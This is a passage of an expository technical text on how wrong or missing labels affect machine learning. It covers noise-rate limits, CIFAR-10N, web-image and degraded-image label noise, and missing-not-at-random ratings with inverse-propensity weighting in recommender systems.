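"Cat" is the best guess in the first three rows. At a 90% error rate, the labels contain no information about the image, and above that rate "cat" becomes the worst guess.

This explains the result on digits. Rolnick and colleagues drew the random labels from all ten classes, so a tenth of them were correct by chance. At 100 random labels per correct one, 11 labels in 101 were right and 89.1% were wrong, just under the 90% limit. With more random labels, the wrong share gets closer to 90% but never reaches it.

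The limit doesn't show how much data a learner needs to find the right class when that class has only a small lead. At a ratio of α random labels to one correct label, the lead shrinks to 1/(1 + α) of its original size. As with the images that were mostly noise, the total number of examples must then grow with the square of 1 + α. The random labels already multiply the total by 1 + α, so the number of correct labels has to grow only in proportion to 1 + α. In the digit experiments, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy at a ratio of 10 and about 10,000 at a ratio of 50. This is an increase by a factor of 5, close to the 4.6 that this rough calculation predicts.

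Training also has to average out the errors. A network updates its weights after each batch of examples, and in a large batch the effects of random labels on the update roughly cancel. Rolnick and colleagues got better results with batches of 256 than with batches of 32. They also simulated an infinitely large batch by replacing the random labels with their average effect on the loss, and accuracy then stayed level regardless of the number of random labels.

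### A lower limit when errors favour one class

Real mistakes rarely spread evenly over all the wrong classes. Suppose each class gets confused with only s others, all equally often. An image that clearly belongs to class k has the label k with probability 1 − ρ and each of the s wrong labels with probability ρ/s. These are equal when

ρ = s/(s + 1)

This gives a limit of 90% again with nine possible wrong classes, 83% with five, 67% with two, and 50% with one. If 60% of cat photographs have wrong labels, spread evenly over nine classes, "cat" remains the most common label, at 40% against about 7% for each of the others. If the wrong labels are all "dog", then "dog" becomes the most common label, at 60%.

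Rolnick and colleagues had seen this effect in their digit experiments. They used 20 random labels per correct one and gradually skewed the random labels towards particular wrong classes. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the most common wrong label was about as frequent as the correct one.

The 50% limit holds for images whose class is clear, or when two classes are mislabelled as each other at the same rate. Otherwise it can be lower. In the background section's bank example, mislabelling 40% of the defaults was enough to change the best guess for low earners, because one in five low earners actually repaid and all the errors recorded defaults as repayments.

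Oyen and colleagues tested the limits on artificial data in which each class was a cloud of points in a plane. They trained a small network on 100 points per class. As noise increased, accuracy measured against correct labels declined little at first, then dropped sharply near the predicted limit. That limit depended on the number of classes under uniform noise and on s under class-dependent noise.

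### Errors that depend on the image

Both limits assume that every image in a class has the same chance of a wrong label. Feature-dependent noise breaks this assumption, and the limit then applies separately to each group of similar images. Suppose that dogs photographed on grass make up 15% of a dataset, and that two thirds of them are labeled "horse". Only 10% of all labels are wrong, but because "horse" is the majority label in this group, an ideal classifier classifies every dog on grass as a horse and gets 15% of the images wrong. The same number of errors spread evenly over the dataset would not have reduced its accuracy. A later section describes a search for damaging error patterns in tables, including patterns of wrong labels.

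Oyen and colleagues worked out which images an adversary should mislabel to do the most harm. For each image, they divided the probability of the true class by that of the most likely wrong class. An image that is 95% dog and 5% horse has a ratio of 19, while one that is 55% dog and 45% horse has a ratio of 1.2. The most harmful noise gives the images with the highest ratios, which are far from the boundary between the classes, their most likely wrong label.

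Wrong labels near the boundary between dogs and horses do less harm than those far from it. Images of both classes mix near the boundary, so errors in one direction partly cancel errors in the other. If the boundary does move, it changes only predictions that were already uncertain. Far from the boundary, nearly all the images belong to one class, so the errors all go in the same direction and can create a new boundary where none should exist.

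On the artificial data, this worst-case noise clearly lowered the network's accuracy when only 10% or 20% of the labels were wrong, while uniform and class-dependent noise had little effect at those rates. Noise near the boundaries was less harmful than the worst-case noise. In Oyen and colleagues' further tests with points in five dimensions, the worst-case noise again did the most harm at low rates, but the gap between it and class-dependent noise shrank as the number of classes grew.

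This is good evidence that the location of errors matters, but weaker evidence that realistic errors are worse than random ones. Oyen and colleagues expect real labelling errors to fall on ambiguous cases near the boundary, such as blurry images. The most damaging errors are instead on the clearest examples, as a saboteur or a labelling rule with a systematic fault would produce.

### A much smaller gap on photographs

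Oyen and colleagues then ran the comparison on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The true class probabilities of photographs are unknown, so they represented each image as a set of numbers that places similar shapes close together, and averaged these representations within each class. For class-dependent noise, they changed labels to the class with the nearest average. For feature-dependent noise, they mainly changed the labels of images that were much closer to their own class's average than to any other, imitating the worst case. The table shows the percent accuracy of a network with no protection against wrong labels when each class has one possible wrong label.

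| Share of labels wrong | CIFAR-10, class-dependent | CIFAR-10, feature-dependent | CIFAR-100, class-dependent | CIFAR-100, feature-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 78.15 | 76.92 | 57.44 | 53.80 |
| 40% | 58.94 | 59.86 | 42.24 | 37.17 |
| 60% | 35.26 | 35.89 | 24.32 | 20.38 |

On CIFAR-10, class-dependent and feature-dependent noise do about the same harm, and with 40% of labels wrong, feature-dependent noise does slightly less. The paper gives no error bars for these runs, so differences of about a point mean little. The gap is four or five points on CIFAR-100, and it also widens when the errors spread over more classes. With five wrong alternatives and 60% of labels wrong, the CIFAR-10 network scored 48.70 under class-dependent noise and 40.70 under feature-dependent noise.

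Memorisation probably explains why the first two columns are so similar. A large network can memorise every training label, including the wrong ones. If it then gave each new image the label of the most similar training image, its accuracy would be about 1 minus the share of wrong labels, wherever the errors lie, because each wrong label would affect only the new images closest to it. That would give 80%, 60% and 40%, close to the measured 78%, 59% and 35%. An ideal classifier would instead follow the majority label in each group of similar images, so it would ignore all scattered errors but reproduce all concentrated ones.

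If this is right, the pattern of errors should matter more for methods that resist memorisation, and at high noise it does. MixUp trains a network on blends of two images and their labels, which makes single labels harder to memorise. At 20% noise on CIFAR-10, it scored 90.62 under class-dependent noise and 88.70 under feature-dependent noise, far above the unprotected network. At 60%, it scored 12.27 under class-dependent noise and 41.75 under feature-dependent noise. When 60% of every class has the same wrong label, a method that learns the majority label is wrong on almost every image, so MixUp did worse than the unprotected network. Feature-dependent noise did less damage here, and at the same overall rate it leaves some groups of images below the 50% limit.

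The choice of fingerprint may also have hidden part of the effect, because an image can be typical of its class in shape but not in the features the network learns. When Oyen and colleagues took the fingerprints from a trained network instead, the results on CIFAR-10 hardly changed. On CIFAR-100, the results changed for CleanLab, a method that removes examples with suspicious labels. At 40% noise, CleanLab scored 32.84 under class-dependent noise and 33.42 under feature-dependent noise with the shape fingerprints, compared with 34.32 and 26.35 with the network fingerprints.

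### Finding wrong labels by their loss

Co-Teaching and DivideMix, two of the best-known protective methods, rely on networks learning broad patterns, such as what most cats look like, before they memorise wrong labels. An image of a cat labelled "ship" contradicts these patterns, so its loss stays high until the network memorises it.

*Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) describes two methods for training on wrongly labelled data, Co-Teaching and DivideMix. Co-Teaching trains two networks side by side, and each learns only from the examples on which the other has the smallest loss. This makes a network less likely to keep confirming its own mistakes. DivideMix fits two overlapping bell curves to the losses and treats the examples in the high-loss group as probably mislabelled. It discards their labels but keeps the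 images as unlabelled training data.

Both methods fail if wrong labels are as easy to learn as correct ones. Uniformly random wrong labels almost never are, so a method tuned on them may perform worse than expected on errors that follow a pattern.

### Labels from paid workers

The most direct comparison between human and artificial errors uses two sets of labels, CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to relabel the 50,000 training images in each of two collections, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The comparison treats the original labels as correct.

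For CIFAR-10N, three workers labelled every image. They earned three cents for ten images, with a bonus for the busiest, and took 47 seconds on average. The researchers rejected only answers with an obvious fixed pattern and never used the true labels to screen workers. All three workers agreed on 60% of the images. Wei and colleagues made several training sets from the answers:

- Taking a single worker's label for each image gives about 18% wrong labels.
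- Taking the majority label gives 9% wrong labels.
- The "worst" set uses a wrong label wherever at least one of the three workers gave one, and has 40% wrong labels.

Assembling the worst set requires knowing the correct labels, so no ordinary annotation project would produce it. It is a stress test made of human errors. Even the 18% figure depends on the annotators' working conditions. An earlier project, CIFAR-10H, had no time limit and removed careless workers, and only about 5% of its individual labels were wrong.

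In CIFAR-100N, each image was labelled by one worker, who first chose one of 20 broad groups and then a class within it. Workers chose the wrong class for 40% of the images and the wrong group for 26%. Some of these errors are debatable. For example, several photographs of a man holding a flatfish are officially labelled "flatfish", but the workers chose "man".

The errors depended on the image as well as the class. Wei and colleagues split each class into five groups of similar images and checked how often each group received each wrong label. The groups differed far more than chance would explain. On CIFAR-100N, about half of the classes showed the effect clearly, while a single row of a transition matrix adequately described the errors in each of the others. Corrections that invert the matrix, covered in a later section, work poorly where the matrix describes the errors poorly.

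To isolate this dependence on the image, the researchers generated artificial errors with the same transition matrix. If workers labeled 10% of trucks as automobiles, for example, the researchers gave that label to 10% of trucks chosen at random. The table gives percent accuracy with human errors, then with the matched artificial errors.

| Training labels | Share wrong | Plain training | Co-Teaching | DivideMix |
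|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, majority | 9% | 87.8 / 92.1 | 91.2 / 91.6 | 95.0 / 95.5 |
| CIFAR-10N, first worker | 17% | 85.0 / 91.0 | 90.3 / 91.0 | 95.2 / 95.6 |
| CIFAR-10N, worst | 40% | 77.7 / 86.7 | 83.8 / 85.7 | 92.6 / 93.6 |
| CIFAR-100N | 40% | 55.5 / 56.7 | 60.4 / 59.6 | 71.1 / 71.8 |

With the original labels, plain training reached 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The majority labels lowered that by five points, and the matched artificial errors lowered it by less than one. This supports the claim that random errors understate the harm of real ones. The comparison is strict because the artificial errors were built to match which classes people confuse, and only the choice of images within each class was random.

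Wei and colleagues found that networks memorised wrong human labels more readily than artificial ones. People tend to mislabel trucks that look like cars, and the label "automobile" fits those pictures well enough for the network to learn it early. Wrong labels may also exceed the 50% limit from the earlier analysis within some groups of similar images, even if they stay below it in the class as a whole.

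Training methods that guard against memorising wrong labels remove most of the accuracy gap between human and artificial errors. On the worst set, the gap is nine percentage points for plain training, two for Co-Teaching and one for DivideMix. ELR, another such method, did slightly better with the human errors (83.6%) than with the artificial ones (81.9%). A developer therefore has much less reason to worry about where the errors fall when using DivideMix than when using plain training.

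On CIFAR-100N, the gap between human and artificial errors for plain training is only 1.2 points, which is within the variation between runs. One possible reason is that the transition matrix already captures much of what makes the human errors harmful. For pine trees, shrews and streetcars, the workers' most common answer was a wrong class, and the artificial labels reproduce that. Training details also affect accuracy. Plain training on CIFAR-10 with 40% artificial errors scored 87% in these experiments and 59% in those of Oyen and colleagues, a larger difference than any between human and artificial errors.

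### Wrong pictures from the web

Many image collections start with a search engine. Someone searches for "ladybug" and gives every downloaded image that label, although some show other insects. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, measured the effect of such errors at controlled rates. They collected search results for the 100 ImageNet classes in Mini-ImageNet and the 196 car models in Stanford Cars. Three to five people checked each of 212,588 images. The researchers then replaced between 5% and 80% of the correct training images with wrong ones from the search results, keeping the label. For comparison, they randomly changed the labels of the same share of original images.

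The table shows the accuracy of plain training when 40% of the examples have wrong labels. "Peak" is the highest accuracy at any point during training, and "final" is the accuracy at the end. "Fine-tuned" networks had already trained on ImageNet with clean labels.

| | Random label changes: peak | Final | Wrong web images: peak | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet, from scratch | 56.9% | 43.5% | 64.5% | 54.7% |
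| Mini-ImageNet, fine-tuned | 81.6% | 61.0% | 80.7% | 74.0% |
| Stanford Cars, from scratch | 40.4% | 37.2% | 77.4% | 76.9% |
| Stanford Cars, fine-tuned | 69.3% | 56.8% | 82.2% | 81.4% |

By the end of training, web errors did less harm than random ones in every row, by as much as 40 points on Stanford Cars. The one exception to this finding is the peak accuracy of networks fine-tuned on Mini-ImageNet, which was about equal for both kinds of error and, averaged over all the noise levels, slightly higher with random errors (82.3% against 81.6%). These networks had already trained on the same classes with correct labels, so they classified most images correctly at the start and got worse as they memorised the new labels. A developer can keep the peak accuracy only by stopping training at the right moment, and finding that moment requires some correctly labelled images.

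This result is the opposite of the one in CIFAR-10N, probably because of what the mislabelled images show. Every CIFAR-10 image belongs to one of the ten classes, so labelling a truck "automobile" trains the network to get trucks wrong. A web image of a fly labelled "ladybug" does little harm if the test set contains no flies. Rolnick and colleagues had already found the same with artificial errors. When they added CIFAR-100 images with random CIFAR-10 labels, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only half as much as when the mislabelled images came from CIFAR-10 itself, and images of pure static had no noticeable effect. Mislabelled web images also tend to resemble the class they are labelled as, so a picture of a similar car may still help the network learn.

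Oyen and colleagues object that the comparison is hard to interpret because web images differ from the originals in style as well as in whether their labels are correct. Jiang and colleagues had checked this by building another version entirely from web images, some labeled correctly and some incorrectly. Accuracy varied with the noise level about as little as in the main version, and far less than with random errors, so a difference in style does not explain the result.

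Whether random or web errors do more harm can depend on the training method. Jiang and colleagues developed MentorMix, which blends images as MixUp does but gives more weight to examples with a small loss. In networks trained from scratch on Mini-ImageNet with half the examples mislabelled, MentorMix raised peak accuracy from 52.9% to 69.2% for random errors, but only from 60.9% to 63.3% for web errors. Random errors did more damage without MentorMix, but they were so easy to recognise that the network did better with them when MentorMix was used. On Stanford Cars, web errors were still less harmful on average, even with MentorMix.

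### Labels given to degraded pictures

CILN, a benchmark from June 2026, contains label errors with a known cause. Islam and colleagues degraded CIFAR-10 images in 15 ways, including blur, fog, low contrast and heavy compression, each at three levels of severity, which gave 45 settings with 22,500 images each. Four image models labelled the degraded images, and the researchers kept one model's label for each image, chosen at random. Between 8% and 75% of the labels were wrong, depending on the setting.

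They compared CILN with PL-IDN, an older benchmark in which deliberately imperfect models label undamaged pictures. Errors depend on the image in both benchmarks, so the comparison shows how much two kinds of feature-dependent noise can differ but does not measure the effect of random noise. The table matches settings with similar error rates. All networks were trained on the undamaged pictures, with the wrong labels left in.

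| Source of the labels | Share wrong | Plain training | Co-Teaching | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PL-IDN, low | 10.8% | 84.4% | 85.6% | 69.2% |
| CILN, mild frost | 10.1% | 85.0% | 86.8% | 71.9% |
| PL-IDN, medium | 19.4% | 79.1% | 82.3% | 68.8% |
| CILN, moderate snow | 19.4% | 78.9% | 84.3% | 67.6% |
| PL-IDN, high | 47.8% | 63.3% | 65.8% | 57.8% |
| CILN, severe loss of contrast | 47.3% | 59.1% | 42.8% | 45.2% |
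| CILN, moderate pixel noise | 49.2% | 60.6% | 44.9% | 45.8% |

When up to about 20% of labels are wrong, each method scores nearly the same on both benchmarks, PL-IDN and CILN. When around 50% are wrong, plain training scores only three or four points lower on CILN than on PL-IDN, but Co-Teaching scores more than 20 points lower and DivideMix about 12. At this noise level, Co-Teaching is slightly better than plain training on PL-IDN but 16 points worse on CILN.

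Islam and colleagues trace the failure to what they call attractor classes. When pixel noise hides the details, the labelling models label many different things "frog". The share of images labelled "frog" rises by 22 percentage points, and only 24% of the images with that label are frogs. Under severe loss of contrast, the attractor class is "cat". A network trained on so many "frog" labels soon predicts "frog" readily, so these labels have a small loss whether or not they are right. Co-Teaching then keeps them and drops correct labels from other classes.

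The paper also suggests that a wrong label is easy to learn because it matches the degraded picture. This is at most part of the explanation, because the networks in the table never saw the degraded pictures. When Co-Teaching trained on the degraded pictures, its score was almost the same with pixel noise (44.7%) but fell much further with the loss of contrast, to 22.1%, so the match between picture and label may add to the damage in that case.

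The DivideMix results suggest a problem with the training set-up more than a weakness against this kind of noise. The method trails plain training by about 15 points even with 10% wrong labels, but it scored 95% on the CIFAR-10N majority labels. The set-up here used fewer than half as many images.

People also seem unlikely to make the errors that defeat Co-Teaching. Islam and colleagues compared their labels with CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 human answers per image, using a distance that runs from 0 for identical distributions of answers to 1 for completely different ones. The distance was 0.13 for the mild frost setting and 0.49 for the severe loss of contrast. The ten settings closest to the human answers all used mild weather effects or mild digital damage. On the worst CIFAR-10N labels, where people got 40% wrong, Co-Teaching beat plain training by six points.

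## Song ratings that are missing because of the rating

The photographs in the last section all had labels, though some were wrong. In a recommender system, which predicts what people will like from past ratings, most labels are missing. For a music service, the inputs are a listener and a song, and the label is the rating. According to Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2011), in *Recommender Systems*, rating datasets typically contain 1% to 5% of all possible ratings, most of them high. On YouTube, which then used stars, about 90% of ratings were the maximum. People may like nearly everything, or they may mostly rate what they like, and the recorded ratings are consistent with both explanations.

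### Yahoo's random songs

Yahoo's internet radio service, LaunchCast, let listeners rate the current song from one to five stars and used the ratings to choose what to play. In August and September 2006, 35,786 listeners joined a study reported in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2007). They answered questions about their rating habits and then rated ten songs drawn at random from a fixed set of 1,000, with a 30-second clip of each. The main analysis covers the 5,400 participants who had already rated at least ten of those 1,000 songs in normal use, so it can compare the ratings they chose to give with their ratings of random songs.

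Four and five stars were many times rarer among the random songs. People might simply rate more harshly in a survey, but in about 1,700 cases a listener had rated the same song both ways, and the two ratings agreed well. (This check covers only songs that the listener had once chosen to rate.)

Sixty-five percent of participants said that their opinion of a song affects whether they rate it. The table compares participants' more detailed answers with the estimated probability that a listener with a given opinion of a song had rated it. Marlin and colleagues calculated this estimate using data from 400 participants. For each star value, they divided the share of all listener–song pairs that received that rating in normal use by the value's share of the random ratings. The opinions correspond only approximately to star values.

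| Opinion of the song | Say they rate such songs "very often" | Stars | Chance that the rating is on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 77.6% | 1 | 1.4% |
| Don't like | 64.2% | 2 | 1.1% |
| Neutral | 36.5% | 3 | 2.7% |
| Like | 72.6% | 4 | 6.3% |
| Love | 93.9% | 5 | 22.5% |

A five-star opinion was 16 times as likely to be on record as a one-star opinion. The survey answers can't explain a gap that large, since most people say they very often rate the songs they hate when they hear them. But LaunchCast probably played few songs that its listeners hated.

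This makes the gaps harder to classify. They would be MAR if the station had picked songs purely from recorded ratings and listeners had rated whatever it played. They are MNAR to the extent that listeners' unrecorded opinions determined which songs they rated. Marlin and colleagues concede that the difference between the two sets of ratings does not settle the question, so they also rely on the survey answers to argue for MNAR.

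The bias can also favour low ratings. *Probabilistic Matrix Factorization with Non-random Missing Data* (Hernández-Lobato, Houlsby and Ghahramani, 2014) gives the example of stationery, which people rate only when it is defective because they expect it to work.

### How far the models were off

Marlin and colleagues trained a model on about 218,000 ratings that 10,000 listeners gave to songs they chose to rate, then tested it on 50,000 ratings of random songs. The model sorts listeners into groups with similar tastes and learns how likely each group is to give each song each number of stars. Its predictions were off by 1.21 stars on average. When the researchers gave the model the response rates in the table's last column, the error fell to 0.71. Without those rates, adding more taste groups made the model fit the ratings of chosen songs better and the ratings of random songs slightly worse.

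Learning the response rates and the tastes together worked better than the plain model, but the result was still far from 0.71, even with strong hints about the right rates. The model tended to converge on a solution in which almost all the missing ratings were twos.

Testing only on songs that listeners chose to rate would have hidden the problem. In *Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data*, Marlin and Zemel (2009) tested five models on ratings of both randomly selected and listener-chosen songs, using 15,400 listeners. On random songs, the two models that allowed for value-dependent gaps predicted best. On chosen songs, the plain taste-group model beat both of them. Marlin and Zemel say in their conference slides that the biases in training and testing cancel out. In the extreme case, where people record only five-star ratings, a model that always predicts five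 stars has zero test error, even if every missing rating is a one.

Ordinary test scores can improve even as the bias gets worse. In *Missing Data Problems in Machine Learning*, Marlin (2008) used ratings from 15,000 people who had each rated the same ten jokes, and deleted some of the ratings with an increasing preference for deleting low ones. The plain model's error on the remaining ratings fell because those ratings became more alike and so easier to predict.

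### The odds rule

A short formula gives the size of the distortion. Suppose a label is either a or b, and x stands for the inputs. By Bayes' rule,

P(a | x, recorded) = P(a | x) × P(recorded | a, x) / P(recorded | x)

The same equation holds for b. Dividing one by the other removes the last term and leaves

odds of a among recorded labels = true odds of a × (response rate of a / response rate of b)

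Suppose 500 of 1,000 listeners like a song and 500 dislike it, but only 30% of those who like it rate it, while everyone who dislikes it does. The record then contains 150 likes and 500 dislikes, so the model learns that the probability of liking the song is 150/650, or 0.23, instead of 0.5. The formula gives the same result, since the true odds are 1, the recorded odds are 0.3, and 0.3/1.3 = 0.23. It also explains the result for the bank in the background section, which had incomes for 10% of its defaulters and 90% of its repayers. The true odds of default among low earners were 4, so the recorded odds were 4 × 0.1/0.9 = 0.44, a probability of 31%.

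If equal numbers of listeners would give a song one star and five stars, then at the Yahoo response rates, 94% of the recorded one- and five-star ratings would be fives.

If response depends only on the inputs, both classes have the same response rate at any given x, so the factor is 1, however uneven the inputs become. Suppose half of all pop fans rate what they hear but only 2% of jazz fans do, regardless of whether they like it. The data will contain few ratings from jazz fans, but the share of likes among those ratings will still be right on average. The Yahoo data are also uneven, in this case across songs. *Candidate Set Sampling for Evaluating Top-N Recommendation* (2023) measures this unevenness on a scale from 0 (every song has equally many ratings) to 1, and reports 0.56 for the chosen ratings and 0.08 for the random ones. Since the song is an input, this unevenness alone would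 not bias a prediction for a given song.

It can still do harm in other ways. The estimate for jazz fans is based on little data, and a model too simple to treat the two groups separately will mostly fit the pop fans. An average over all recorded ratings will also mostly reflect pop fans.

If the factor is the same for every input but differs from 1, it scales all the odds equally. The model still ranks cases correctly, so its AUC is unaffected, but its probabilities and cut-offs are wrong. With a factor of 0.3, a recorded probability of 50% corresponds to a true one of 77%. A factor that varies between songs can also change the ranking. If 60% of listeners like song A but its factor is 0.3, its recorded share of likes is 31%. Song B, which 50% like and whose factor is 1, then looks like the better recommendation.

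All of this concerns missing labels; missing inputs, such as hospital tests that nobody ordered, follow different rules.

### Weighting each rating by its rarity

If the response rates are known, an analyst can correct the distortion with the same kind of weighting that corrected the bank's default rate in the background section. A rating that had a 20% chance of being recorded counts five times. This method is called inverse-propensity weighting, where the propensity is the chance that a rating is recorded. Survey statisticians have long used it, and *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) applied it to recommender systems.

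In a simple example, two listeners each love one of two songs and hate the other, so the rating table has four cells. A rating has an 80% chance of being recorded if the listener loves the song and a 20% chance if the listener hates it. We want to find the average error of a useless model that predicts five stars for everything.

| Cell | True rating | Propensity | Weight | Error of "always five" |
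|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, song 1 | 5 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 0 |
| Ann, song 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 5 | 4 |
| Ben, song 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 5 | 4 |
| Ben, song 2 | 5 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 0 |

The true average error of "always five" is 8/4 = 2 stars. Over many such cells, only a fifth of the recorded ratings are ones, so its unweighted average error is 0.8. A model that is off by one star in every cell is much better, but its unweighted average error would be 1.0, so it would rank below "always five".

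The weighted estimate multiplies each recorded error by its weight, adds up the results and divides by the number of cells, including the empty ones. A recorded one-star rating adds 4 × 5/4 = 5 to the estimate. This happens a fifth of the time, so each hated song contributes 1 on average, and the two hated songs together contribute 2, the true value. The weights cancel any pattern of propensities in the same way, provided that none is zero. If nobody ever records a one-star rating, weighting cannot correct for the missing ratings.

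However, the estimate is unstable. In this tiny example, it is 0 in 64% of cases, 5 in 32% and 10 in 4%. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of cells usually makes it more stable but introduces a small bias. For example, if both fives and one of the ones are recorded, the estimate drops from 5 to 20/7.5 ≈ 2.7.

Schnabel and colleagues first tested the weights on a table of film ratings in which they had filled in every cell, so they knew the true errors. They revealed 5% of the ratings, favouring high ones, and compared two artificial predictors. One wrongly predicted five stars for some one-star ratings, and the other did so for an equal number of four-star ratings. The true average errors were 0.102 stars for the first and 0.026 for the second. Without weights, the estimates were 0.011 and 0.173, which made the worse predictor look better. The weighted estimates matched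 the true errors to three decimals.

Training uses the same weights, multiplying each rating's contribution to the loss by its weight. The researchers used matrix factorisation, which gives every listener and song a short list of numbers and predicts the rating from how well the two lists match. They tested it on the Yahoo data and a new dataset in which 290 paid workers browsed an online shop with 300 coats. Each worker rated 24 coats of their own choosing and 16 random ones. The table gives the average error, in stars, on the random items. It includes the model of Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, which can learn a separate pattern of missing ratings for each user and item.

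| Method | Yahoo songs | Coats |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation, unweighted | 1.154 | 0.920 |
| Matrix factorisation, weighted | 0.810 | 0.860 |
| Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, gaps treated as MAR | 1.179 | 0.892 |
| Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, gaps treated as MNAR | 1.177 | 0.884 |

Weighting cut the mean absolute error by 30% on songs and 7% on coats. The elaborate model of which ratings are missing was barely more accurate than its MAR version. Marlin and Zemel's earlier, far simpler model, with a single response rate per star value, had a mean absolute error of 0.770 on the songs. This was slightly better than weighting, although weighting had a lower squared error.

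### Where the weights come from

In practice, the analyst has to estimate the propensities. For the Yahoo songs, Schnabel and colleagues estimated one propensity per star value, which required knowing how common each value really is. They took those frequencies from 5% of the random ratings (about 2,700), a kind of sample that most companies don't have.

For the coats, they predicted the propensities from recorded facts such as the shopper's age and the type of coat. This needs no random ratings, but it assumes that once these facts are known, a shopper's opinion doesn't affect which coats they rate. Under that assumption, the odds rule implies that the missing ratings would not bias a flexible model, so the weights probably helped mainly by shifting a simple model's fit toward coats that few people looked at.

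The recorded data can't show whether such an assumption is true. Suppose two groups of listeners hear a song, and the service counts how many don't rate it.

| | Recorded likes | Recorded dislikes | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 15% | 50% | 35% |
| Group 2 | 6% | 80% | 14% |

Whether people respond may depend only on their opinion. In that case, the response rates can be calculated from the table using an argument by the statistician Glonek, which Marlin extends to star ratings. Dividing the recorded share of likes by the response rate of likers gives the true share of likers, and the same calculation works for dislikers. The two true shares must add up to 1 in each group, which gives two equations with two unknowns. The only solution is that 30% of likers and 100% of dislikers respond, so the true shares of likers in the two groups are 50% and 20%.

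Whether people respond may instead depend only on their group. In that case, 65% of group 1 and 86% of group 2 respond regardless of their opinion, and the true shares are 23% and 7%. Both explanations produce exactly the same table, so we can't tell which is right by collecting more data of this kind.

Schnabel and colleagues reply that imperfect weights are good enough if they improve on treating all ratings alike. The four-cell example gives this some support. If we wrongly set the propensity of one-star ratings to 0.4, the estimated error of "always five" is 1.0 instead of 2, but the estimated error of the model that is off by one star everywhere is 0.75, so the better model still has the lower estimated error. In their experiments, weighting never did worse than no weighting, even with poor propensity estimates. But the propensities in those experiments depended only on the rating, as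 their method assumed, and the estimates were poor only because the random sample was small. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about weights built on a wrong assumption.

More recent work tries to depend less on the weights. Doubly robust estimation starts with a guess at the error in every cell, then uses the weighted recorded ratings only to correct the guesses. If we guess an error of 3 for the hated songs and 0 for the loved ones, the starting estimate is 1.5. Each recorded one-star rating adds (4 − 3) × 5/4 = 1.25. The average is still exactly 2, but the possible results are now 1.5, 2.75 and 4 instead of 0, 5 and 10. As *PUID* (2026) explains, the method is right in the long run if either the guesses or the propensities are right. But a hidden influence on who responds can make both wrong, since the guesses usually come from the same selectively recorded ratings.

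Another approach is to admit that the weights are uncertain. *Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems* (2025) describes a method that lets the true propensities differ from the estimated ones by up to a chosen amount and trains the model against the worst case in that range. If the weight of 5 in the example could be anything from 2.5 to 10, the average error of "always five" would lie between 1 and 4. The analyst has to choose the range, and the ratings can't tell them whether it is wide enough. (A later section covers bounds that need no such choice.)

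*AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) instead uses information from outside the ratings, because recorded ratings generally can't determine the true average. It relies on a shadow variable, a measurement that is related to the missing rating but has no influence of its own on whether the person responds. An AI model's guess at a customer's satisfaction, based on a support conversation, might qualify. Such a guess can serve the same purpose as the two groups in the table above if silence depends only on opinion. That assumption is still needed, but it may be easier to defend for a guess that the customer never sees than for age or taste in music.

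These replies all still require outside knowledge, and the most dependable source of it is a small number of ratings for randomly chosen songs. The response rates that cut the error on Yahoo songs from 1.21 to 0.71 came from just 400 listeners.

### When gaps in the labels are informative

Selective gaps can also do less harm than random ones. In *Informative Label Missingness in Multiclass Classification*, Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan (August 2026) analysed datasets in which an expert labels some cases and leaves others blank. They assume that the chance of a blank depends on the case's features but, given those features, not on its true class. By the odds rule, such gaps cause no bias, which leaves only the question of how much information is lost.

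Suppose two species of beetle differ in length, and the expert skips specimens that could be either. If the blanks cluster around 12 mm, the boundary between the species must lie near 12 mm. The blanks themselves help to locate it. Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan express this as a balance of Fisher information, a measure of how precisely data determine a model's parameters:

information with gaps = information with all labels − information in the lost labels + information in the pattern of gaps

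When labels are missing completely at random, the last term is zero, so the missing labels can only reduce the information in the sample. When the difficult cases are the ones left unlabelled, the last term can exceed the information lost. Ahfock and McLachlan showed in 2020, for a simple case with two classes, that a partly labelled sample can then produce a better classifier than a fully labelled one. The new analysis extends this to any number of classes and shows that samples should be compared by their information about where the boundaries between classes lie, rather than by their total information. A partly labelled sample can therefore produce a better classifier even if it leaves other parameters less certain.

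The benefit requires a fairly strong pattern. Suppose the number of blanks stays the same while the expert's tendency to skip difficult cases grows from zero. The information lost with the labels changes in proportion to that tendency, but the information in the pattern grows only with the square of the tendency. At a tendency of 0.1, in arbitrary units, the first is of order 0.1 and the second of order 0.01. Labels of difficult cases are usually the most informative, so an expert who skips them only slightly more often may do more harm than random gaps would. In the paper's calculations with three classes, whether the missing labels helped or harmed depended on the strength of the pattern, the share of blanks and how far the classes overlapped.

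The analyst also has to model the expert's reasons for skipping cases, and the theory assumes that this model is correct and the sample is large. Someone who drops the unlabelled beetles learns nothing from which labels are missing and still lacks the labels nearest the boundary.

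## Hospital tests that were never ordered

A blank in a hospital record is usually a missing input, unlike a missing song rating. Every blood test that no doctor ordered leaves a blank, and doctors usually order a test because they suspect something. The test results are generally missing not at random (MNAR), because the blanks depend on suspicions that nobody wrote down. This dependence can help a model predict how patients will fare.

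### Orders and survival in two Boston hospitals

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured how much an order for a laboratory test reveals about a patient. Their data cover 272 types of test and 669,452 patients treated at two large Boston hospitals between July 2005 and July 2006. The outcome was whether the hospitals' records listed the patient as alive three years after that period ended.

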